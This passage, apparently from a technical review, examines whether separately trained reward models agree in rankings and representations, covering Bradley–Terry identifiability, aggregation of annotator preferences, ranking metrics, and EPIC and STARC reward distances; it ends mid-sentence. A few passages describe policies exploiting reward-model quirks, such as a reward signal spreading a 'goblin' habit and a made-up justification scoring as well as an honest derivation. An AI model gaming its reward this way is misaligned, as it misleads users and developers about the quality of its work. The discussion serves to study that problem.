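# Do independently trained reward models converge? Agreement in their rankings and internal representations

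## What a reward model is and what agreement between two of them would mean

A reward model is a language model that developers have converted into a scorer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is supposed to be higher when people would like the response more. Developers train it on comparisons between pairs of responses, made by people or by language models standing in for them. They then use its scores to train a second language model, called the policy. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF is now one of several stages in making a chat model, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

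Developers use a separate reward model because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Training the reward model on a finite set of these choices produces a function that can score any response, including those no annotator saw.

### How developers make one

Training starts from a base model: a language model that has already learnt from a large body of text and often from examples of following instructions as well. At each position in a text, the base model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next word. To make a reward model, developers take that final layer off and put a reward head in its place. The head is usually one weight vector. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*,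 write the result as

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{h}_{[x,y]}\mathbf{W}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\mathbf{h}$ the hidden state at the last token of the response and $\mathbf{W}$ the weights of the head. Whatever the model has extracted from the text must pass through $\mathbf{h}$ to affect the score, which is why Huo and colleagues call it the "preference representation".

Training usually adjusts the whole network and the head together. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, put a linear head on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, and found that one pass through the preference data worked best. *OR Else* (2026) describes a version that needs much less compute, training only a small two-layer head on 8,000 comparisons while a one-billion-parameter Llama model stays frozen.

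Each comparison is a preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the one the annotator preferred. The label is relative. Both responses may be wrong, and the preferred one is then merely the less bad. To get from labels to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the gap between the two rewards:

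$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative log-probability of the label that the annotator actually gave, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the preferred response and $y^{-}$ the rejected one.

In an example from Huo and colleagues, someone asks what mitochondria do in a cell. One response is short and correctly says they generate energy. The other is long and technical, and wrongly says they build proteins. A released reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, gave the first response 1.23 and the second −0.92. The gap is 2.15, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the probability that a person prefers the short, correct answer is about 90%, and the loss on this pair would be 0.11. The loss would have been $\log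 2$, or about 0.69, if the two scores had been equal, and 2.26 if they had been swapped.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to that prompt doesn't change the loss. Preference data therefore never determine a unique reward function, and any comparison of two reward models has to account for this.

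### How the scores reach the policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. The result depends only on which response ranks first.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual objective is

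$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting. That drift can be large. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, cite an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the divergence under best-of-n, which comes to about 1.8 for sixteen samples, and their reinforcement learning runs went much further than best-of-n did. The further a policy drifts, the less its responses resemble the ones that annotators compared, and the more the outcome depends on how the reward model happens to extrapolate.

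In reinforcement learning too, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as the order of the responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that, for a simplified kind of policy, a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train the policy arbitrarily slowly. This happens when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

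### How independent is "independently trained"?

Two separately trained reward models may have almost everything in common or very little. The most similar ones share the same base model, data and training recipe, and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, which sets the head's starting weights and the order of the preference pairs.

The pretraining seed affects an earlier stage of training. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their seed, which determined the initial weights and which part of the text corpus each copy saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size, some of which shared a pretraining run. Experiments like this are rare because pretraining is expensive.

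Reward models can also differ in their base models, which may be more or less closely related. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built some reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and others on Tulu 3 8B, both instruction-tuned from the same pretrained model, and found that the choice affected performance. Base models from different companies are less closely related. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built on different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When the two scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

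The preference data can differ as well. Two runs might use random halves of one dataset, with the same annotators and instructions, or two datasets that share only their format. The training objective and other details of the recipe can also vary. Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty that pulls each pair's scores towards zero. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap so that strong preferences had to produce larger gaps, but it dropped the margin for Llama 3. The number of passes through the data also varies.

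Reward models trained separately can be less independent than they seem. Eisenstein and colleagues point to an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate portions of the preference data, used one to train a policy and kept the other to check the results. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the check may have missed errors that the two shared. Released models have a similar problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models can favour the phrasing of familiar language models, and that a few model families supply much of the text in the widely used open preference datasets. Separate teams may therefore have trained their reward models on text from the same few model families.

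The same degree of agreement can therefore mean different things. If two runs differ only in their fine-tuning seed, agreement is weak evidence of a common target because the runs had little opportunity to diverge, but disagreement would be strong evidence against one. If two reward models have different ancestry and different data, agreement is stronger evidence of a common target, and disagreement is weaker evidence against one because it has many possible explanations.

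### Accuracy, rankings, representations

Two reward models might also converge in any of three respects. The first is accuracy, which developers usually report. It is the share of held-out preference pairs (pairs not used in training) in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Some benchmarks are stricter. Malik and colleagues require the model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%.

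Two reward models can be equally accurate and still rank responses differently. In the mitochondria question, the winning response was both correct and short, and Huo and colleagues note that we cannot tell from the scores alone which quality earned the reward. One reward model might put correctness first and use brevity to break ties, while another does the reverse. Both would rank a short correct answer at the top and a long false one at the bottom. If the held-out pairs never set a long correct answer against a short false one, both models score 100%. But if a policy produces exactly that pair, best-of-n selection returns the correct answer with the first model and the false one with the second.

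Real accuracies are well below 100%, so two models can disagree even on the held-out pairs. The 3-billion-parameter reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained to judge summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across seeds. Two models that are each right 71.4% of the time could agree on every pair if they make the same mistakes, or on as few as 43% if they never make the same mistake. If their mistakes were statistically independent, they would agree on about 59%. Given the same sixteen new summaries, two of these reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time.

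In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of policies trained on it. They trained ten reward models from one Llama 3 base model, flipping a different share of the preference labels each time, and treated each in turn as the true reward for judging the other nine. Accuracy predicted policy quality only roughly, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for reinforcement learning, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

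The second comparison is therefore of rankings, or whether two reward models put the same responses to the same prompt in the same order. But even a single reward model may rank responses inconsistently. *RMGAP* (2026) includes a test of whether a model keeps four responses in the same order when the prompt is paraphrased, and treats this as separate from accuracy. Some of the disagreement between two models may come from this kind of instability within each model.

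The third is the hidden state that the reward head takes as input. Two models can produce the same scores from different hidden states. Rotating every $\mathbf{h}$ in some fixed way and rotating $\mathbf{W}$ to compensate leaves all the scores unchanged, so researchers need similarity measures that ignore such changes. Models with similar hidden states can also produce different scores. For example, two reward models might represent correctness and length in much the same way and differ only in how their heads weight the two.

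### One target or many

Preference training has a stable target if it reaches the same reward function, up to differences with no practical effect, whatever the seed, the base model or the sample of preferences. Developers could then treat competent reward models as more or less interchangeable. If each run finds its own target instead, a developer who picks a checkpoint is also choosing, probably unintentionally, what the policy will become.

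Whether reward models agree matters because developers usually optimise a policy against one particular reward model, and the policy picks up that model's peculiarities as well as what it got right. Eisenstein and colleagues found their policies "highly tuned" to the specific reward model used to train them. As training went on, other reward models trained on the same preferences agreed less and less about the policy's responses.

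OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models picked up an odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, mainly from a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score responses with the creature words above responses to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its uses of "goblin", but the habit also spread to responses where nobody had selected that personality. OpenAI removed the signal. Its audit leaves open whether a second scorer, trained afresh for the same personality, would also have rewarded the creature words, which would show whether the cause was the instructions or data, or an accident in one training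 run.

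## What preference data determine about a reward function, in theory

Two training runs can fit the same preference data perfectly and still end with different reward functions. Some of the differences have no effect on any policy, but others matter a great deal, and collecting more comparisons removes only some of those.

### The constant that cancels

The Bradley–Terry loss ignores any constant added to the scores of all the responses to one prompt. Call the constant $C(x)$, since it can differ from prompt to prompt. It cancels in every comparison:

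$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_a)+C(x)]-[r(x,y_b)+C(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big)$$

The starting weights and the details of training settle the value of $C(x)$, and they can settle it differently for every prompt.

Suppose Model 1 scores three responses to a prompt at 2, 1 and −1, and Model 2 scores them at 7, 6 and 4. Both models imply that a person would prefer the top response to the middle one with probability 73%, the middle one to the bottom one with probability 88%, and the top one to the bottom one with probability 95%. On another prompt, Model 1 scores three responses at 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and Model 2 scores them at −3.5, −4 and −4.5. The implied preferences are again identical. But if we pool all six responses, the two models rank them differently. The response that Model 1 scored at −1 is last in its ranking but third in Model 2's. Correlating the pooled raw scores would therefore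 show disagreement, even though the models make the same prediction about every comparison within a prompt.

Eisenstein and colleagues faced this problem when they combined several reward models into one. If each model has its own constant, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless. In the example, the minimum is always Model 1's score on one prompt and Model 2's on the other. They use a penalty on each pair's scores to fix the constant.

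The constant makes no difference to the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, counts two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions have the same optimal policy. The reason is visible in the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective:

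$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}$$

Adding $C(x)$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so it cancels. If a policy starts by giving the three responses equal probability and $\lambda$ is 1, it ends up giving them probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5% under either reward model.

*From r to Q\** (2024) extends the argument to individual tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. At this level, we can also move reward around within a response by adding a bonus when the text reaches a certain point and taking it back at the next token, which is called potential shaping. Over a complete response, the bonuses cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt. Preferences between complete responses therefore can't determine which tokens earned the reward, but this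 ambiguity doesn't change the optimal policy either.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Within a prompt, Bradley–Terry comparisons determine a lot. Turning the formula round gives

$$r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who choose $y_a$. If 73% choose it, the gap has to be 1. With enough labels on every pair, two runs would have to agree on the size of every gap as well as on the order. Oddly, this works only because people are inconsistent. If everyone always chose the better response, every $p$ would be 0 or 1 and the labels would reveal nothing but the order.

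*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what each kind of data leaves undetermined about a reward function when the learner has unlimited data and correct assumptions about how the data were generated. In the paper's setting, an agent moves through a series of states and receives a reward at each step. For a language model, the state is the text so far and each step adds a token.

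| Data, in unlimited supply | What they leave open | Can this change the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of behaviour | Rewards for steps that cannot happen | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete behaviours | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach; potential shaping | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete behaviours | The same, plus the overall scale, and in some environments any stretching that keeps the order | Yes, if outcomes depend on chance |
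| Choices between lotteries over complete behaviours | Unreachable steps, potential shaping, overall scale | No |
| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the agent goes | No |

"Noisy" here means that the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the results depend heavily on this assumption. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between behaviours that start in different places, so for complete behaviours the shaping amounts to a single constant shared by all starting points. Annotators of chat responses compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant.

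When outcomes depend on chance, the order of the rewards isn't enough to determine the best choice. With rewards of 2, 1 and −1 again, a certain 1 beats a coin toss between 2 and −1, which is worth 0.5 on average. If the top reward is 10 instead, the order is the same, but the coin toss is worth 4.5 and becomes the better choice. Choosing a single response to a prompt involves no chance, so the order is enough to identify the best one. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on more than the order. Doubling the rewards to 4, 2 and −2 raises the probability that the policy in the earlier example puts on the top response from 70.5% to 87.9%.

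What preference data can identify also depends on how people choose. The usual assumption is that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the sum of its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved that under this assumption, even unlimited preferences may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. This can happen when the preferences contain no noise, when behaviours from the same state can differ in length, or when each compared segment is only one step long. Knox and colleagues propose instead that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, and prove that regret-based preferences do identify such a function. The choice of assumption may matter less for ordinary reward models, because the two coincide when both behaviours start from the same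 state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions, but unfinished responses and pieces of a longer conversation do not meet all of them.

Real datasets are also far from unlimited. If a pair of responses has only one label and the network is flexible enough to fit it, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, and never reaches a minimum. The size of the gap then depends on how long training ran and how strongly it penalised large scores. In practice, the data constrain the order of two responses more tightly than the gap between their scores.

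### Split votes and the scale of the scores

The Bradley–Terry model treats every split vote as a sign that two responses are close in quality. But a vote can also split because one of the responses divides opinion. Some newer reward models therefore predict two numbers for each response, a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and take the probability of preferring one response to be

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_a-r_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

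where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that preferences alone cannot determine the scale of a reward model that has a separate mean and standard deviation for each response. For example, means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a 76% probability that the first response is preferred, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem only by assuming that the noise is the same for every response.

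Fang and colleagues address this by adding anchor labels, which record whether a single response clears a fixed threshold of quality. Two thresholds are enough to determine the two unknowns, the response's mean and standard deviation. If the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response clears the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, its mean must be 2 and its standard deviation about 2. The anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. Two models anchored to the same judge would therefore share a scale, but that scale would come from the judge rather than from anyone's preferences.

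### Responses that nobody compared

The theorems about unlimited data assume that the comparisons cover every behaviour the agent could produce, but no preference dataset comes close to covering every response a language model could write. Changing the rewards of responses that annotators never compared, by any amount, leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the agent can reach very different states in training and in use, the learnt reward in the new states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend the data in one way rather than another.

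In the simplest case, the base model is frozen and training adjusts only the reward head $\mathbf{W}$. Each preference pair affects the loss only through the difference between its two hidden states, so each step of plain gradient descent moves $\mathbf{W}$ along some combination of those differences. If no pair differs along some direction, $\mathbf{W}$'s component in that direction keeps the random value set by the fine-tuning seed, unless the recipe includes a penalty that shrinks unused weights. Suppose one direction separates verse from prose and annotators compared only prose with prose. Two heads with different seeds could then agree about all the prose but disagree about poems the policy writes. Training the whole network still leaves part of the reward function undetermined by the data, but that part is much harder to trace.

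This problem is an instance of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Held-out accuracy cannot separate these predictors, so the pipeline returns an arbitrary one, which may not be one that has learnt the right thing. D'Amour and colleagues tested pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records with inputs designed to probe particular behaviours. In every application, choices that had no effect on held-out performance, such as the random seed, changed the results of these tests. Eisenstein and colleagues later applied the concept to reward models.

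D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor the wrong answer. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks predicted the label, so any well-trained classifier would have used them. Similarly, if annotators truly preferred longer answers, every reward model would learn to reward length, and the models would agree. But when the longer answers in the data merely happen to be the correct ones, different runs could settle on different mixtures of length and correctness.

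Preference data don't fully determine a reward function, so independently trained reward models can disagree, but they won't necessarily. Runs that share a base model and training recipe might generalize beyond the data in nearly the same way, while runs from a different base model could agree with each other on a different generalization.

### Annotators who want different things

The discussion so far has assumed that a single reward function underlies the labels. Real labels come from many people, who may want different things, and the reward model's input doesn't identify who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". This includes the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, and passing lapses of attention.

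They prove that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average rate of winning against the others. The proof idea is short. At the minimum of the loss, every response $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $b$. The right-hand side is the Borda count, up to a constant and a rescaling. The left-hand side rises with $r(a)$, so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can represent any function and a small penalty to keep the scores finite.

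Borda counts can produce a ranking that no annotator holds. Suppose a patient asks about a bad test result, and the candidates are a blunt answer, a gentle one and an evasive one. Sixty percent of annotators rank them blunt, gentle, evasive, and the other 40% rank them gentle, evasive, blunt. The blunt answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The gentle answer beats the blunt one 40% of the time and the evasive one every time, so its average is 70%. The evasive answer averages 20%. The reward model therefore learns the order gentle, blunt, evasive, even though most annotators prefer the blunt answer to the gentle one.

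The outcome also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Without the evasive answer, the blunt one wins 60 to 40. So two teams could survey the same people, train perfectly on unlimited labels, and get reward models that rank the blunt and gentle answers in opposite orders, even with the same seed and base model.

Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score such information lower. Yet the few who need it would benefit far more than the others would lose. When the variation between annotators is the same for every response, the learnt ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. In general, though, no algorithm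 can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

Reward models trained on real data show a similar compromise. Annotators labelled some pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture gets no indication of which are which. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and one trained on both for 25.1%.

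Separate runs can still agree. With the penalty, the loss in the theorem has exactly one minimum, so every run on the same unlimited data would reach the same aggregate. Reward models can therefore agree closely with each other even if what they learn doesn't match any individual annotator's preferences.

### When small differences matter

Two reward models that differ only slightly can have very different optimal policies, as Xu (2025) shows in *The Policy Cliff*. A small change in the rewards only slightly changes how much reward the best policy can earn, but it can completely change which policy is best. If two or more responses tie for first place, raising the reward of one by any amount makes it the only optimal choice. A policy that had spread its probability evenly over $m$ tied responses then has to move $(m-1)/m$ of it, which is at least half, to that response. Xu proves that the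 optimal policy changes continuously where the best response is unique and remains so under small changes to the rewards.

Ties between responses that are equally good by the reward model's standard are a problem when that standard leaves something out. If the model scores only the final answer to a problem, an honest derivation and a made-up justification for the same answer will tie, and any small quirk in the scores can determine which one the policy learns.

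Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices spread out, makes the optimal policy change continuously with the reward instead of jumping. The KL penalty has a similar effect, as the formula for the optimal policy shows. Suppose two responses start out equally probable and their scores differ by 0.01. The policy chooses the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.001. How much a small disagreement between reward models matters thus depends on how hard developers optimise.

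Two reward functions can also differ slightly in the sense that they rarely order responses differently. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's pairwise error, roughly how often it orders two sampled responses differently from the true reward. They prove that this error can shrink towards zero while the policy's regret, its shortfall in true reward against a better policy, is arbitrarily large. Their construction requires true rewards with no upper limit. Multiplying the true reward by a million changes no comparison but multiplies the true reward lost to each mistake by a million.

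That failure is somewhat artificial, and Sriraman and Block think that the win rate (how often people would prefer the policy's response to a reference response) is usually the better measure. They prove that, with a well-chosen $n$, best-of-n does about as well on win rate as any method that relies on the same samples and scores. But the part of their bound that comes from reward-model error grows roughly in proportion to $n$. Suppose that the reward model wrongly ranks one response in a thousand above all others. Best-of-16 will return such a response about 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. By the same arithmetic, two reward models that disagree only about that one response in a thousand would look almost identical on ordinary samples but would usually choose different responses under best-of-1,000.

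In theory, two separately trained reward models should agree about responses to the same prompt if those responses resemble the ones annotators compared, and if both runs had plenty of labels and a similar mix of responses. The theory gives no reason to expect their raw scores to match across prompts. It also doesn't guarantee any agreement on responses unlike those in the data, which are the ones optimisation tends to push a policy towards. Only experiments can show how far real reward models diverge on those responses.

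## How agreement in rankings and in representations is measured

Researchers can compare two reward models by the scores they give or by the hidden states that produce those scores. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, calls measures of outputs "functional" and measures of internal activations "representational", and notes that each gives only a partial view.

### Comparing two rankings

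The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of response pairs that both models put in the same order. Kendall's tau puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. For $n$ responses to one prompt,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that the models order alike and $D$ the number they order oppositely. Without ties, pairwise agreement equals $(1+\tau)/2$. A tau of 0.55 therefore means that the models agree on 77.5% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

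Reward models can give different answers the same score, because many compute scores at low numerical precision. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every token in the vocabularies of ten released reward models as a one-word answer. Among one model's top answers, two versions of "bliss" and two of "JOY" tied at 3.922. Variants of Kendall's tau correct for such ties.

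Spearman correlation uses the distance each response moves between the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the change in rank of response $i$,

$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The Spearman correlation squares differences in rank, so one long move lowers it more than several short moves that add up to the same distance. Suppose one model ranks four responses a, b, c, d. A second model ranks them c, b, a, d, and a third ranks them d, a, b, c. Each reverses three of the six pairs, so both have a tau of 0 with the first model. Their Spearman correlations with the first model are 0.2 and −0.2, and the third model's is lower because it moves d from last place to first. A Spearman correlation from one experiment therefore can't be compared directly with a tau from another.

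Top-choice agreement, the measure that matters for best-of-n selection, is the share of prompts on which both models rank the same response first. Two models choosing at random would agree on $1/n$ of prompts. If one model ranks four responses a, b, c, d and another ranks them b, a, c, d, they agree on five of the six pairs. Their tau is 0.67 and their Spearman correlation is 0.8, but best-of-4 returns a different response with each model. If the second model swapped c and d instead, tau and the Spearman correlation would be the same, but both models would rank a first.

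Each reward model can add its own constant to its scores for each prompt, so researchers should compute these measures within each prompt and then average them. Christian and colleagues avoid the issue by analyzing one prompt at a time. Using ranks also removes the differences in scale between their models, which are large. On the prompt about the greatest thing ever, one model's average score was −30.4, while another's was 0.03 with a variance below 0.001.

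The result still depends on which responses the researchers choose. A tau computed over a whole vocabulary includes many pairs of code fragments and stray punctuation that no policy would offer as an answer. If the test set contains only easy pairs, any two competent models will agree on most of them because both are usually right, so researchers need to compare the agreement with the level that the models' accuracies alone would produce.

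### Distances between reward functions

Rankings don't record how large the gaps between scores are, and those sizes affect reinforcement learning. Two measures keep the relative sizes of the gaps but ignore differences that cannot change which policy is best. Both canonicalise each reward function (replace it with a standard equivalent), normalise its scale, and compute the distance between the results.

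Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It canonicalises a reward $R$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ as

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The added terms cancel any potential shaping. The EPIC distance is then

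$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two canonicalised rewards over a chosen sample of steps, called the coverage distribution. Correlation is unaffected by positive scaling, so it takes care of normalisation as well. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and so a distance of about 0.71, which means that a distance of 0.6 is much closer to "unrelated" than it looks.

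For a reward model that scores complete responses, canonicalising reduces to subtracting each prompt's average score. In the earlier example, the two models' scores differed only by a constant on each prompt. Their pooled raw scores have a correlation of 0.51 and a distance of 0.50, but subtracting the prompt averages makes the scores identical and the distance 0. The distance can be positive even when the rankings match perfectly. For example, scores of 2, 1, −1 and 10, 1, −1 have a tau of 1 and a distance of 0.27.

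Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. The loss under $R_A$ from using the best policy for $R_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $K$ is large if the coverage distribution neglects steps that the optimal policies take. This bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.95$ and rewards of plus or minus 1 at every step, returns range from −20 to 20 and no policy can lose more than 40. The bound is at least 320 times the distance, so it conveys nothing unless the distance is below 0.125.

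A large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large regret. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies perform equally well and even opposite rewards produce no regret. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated robotics, where an automated search repeatedly rewrote a reward function. The trained policies improved, but the rewards did not get closer to the benchmark's own reward. Across tasks, the rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 in one suite and +0.08 in the other. Researchers still use EPIC to judge learnt rewards. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance between image-scoring reward models and the true reward in every environment tested.

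Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Their canonicalisation removes potential shaping and also any shifting of reward among the possible outcomes of an action that leaves its expected reward unchanged. One version subtracts the value of the current state and adds the discounted value of the next:

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

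where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected future reward from $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$. The result is divided by its norm, and any ordinary distance between the two normalised functions then serves.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions put all policies in the same order. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under the first reward function. If the second reward function rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

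$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. Skalse and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound: some such pair of policies loses at least a fixed multiple of the same quantity. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Its bound grows with the size of the rewards even where the best and worst policies earn almost the same, and it can give a positive distance to two reward functions that order every policy identically.

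In a test on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. STARC's advantage is harder to achieve in large environments, where researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the estimates put three rewards in the right order of distance from the true reward, but the magnitudes were wrong. A shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 instead of 0, a random reward at 1.38, and the exact opposite at 1.71.

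EPIC and STARC are both hard to apply to individual tokens. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that EPIC needs rewards for most of the conceivable steps. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 of these, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400. The shortage is far worse in text generation, where the only possible next state is the current text plus one token. The paper also argues that STARC's value functions can take about as much computation as the policy training that reward distances are meant to avoid. Subtracting prompt averages from the scores of complete responses avoids both problems.

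Even then, two reward models at distance 0 can train different policies, because both distances ignore the reward's overall scale, which affects the policy under a fixed KL penalty.

### Comparing hidden states

To compare representations, researchers run both models on the same $n$ prompt-response pairs and record the hidden state that each reward head takes as input. They stack these states into a matrix $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other, with one row per input, and centre each matrix by subtracting its column averages. A column of $X$ has no particular relation to the same-numbered column of $Y$, and the two matrices may have different numbers of columns.

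Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, gets round this by comparing relations between inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear version as

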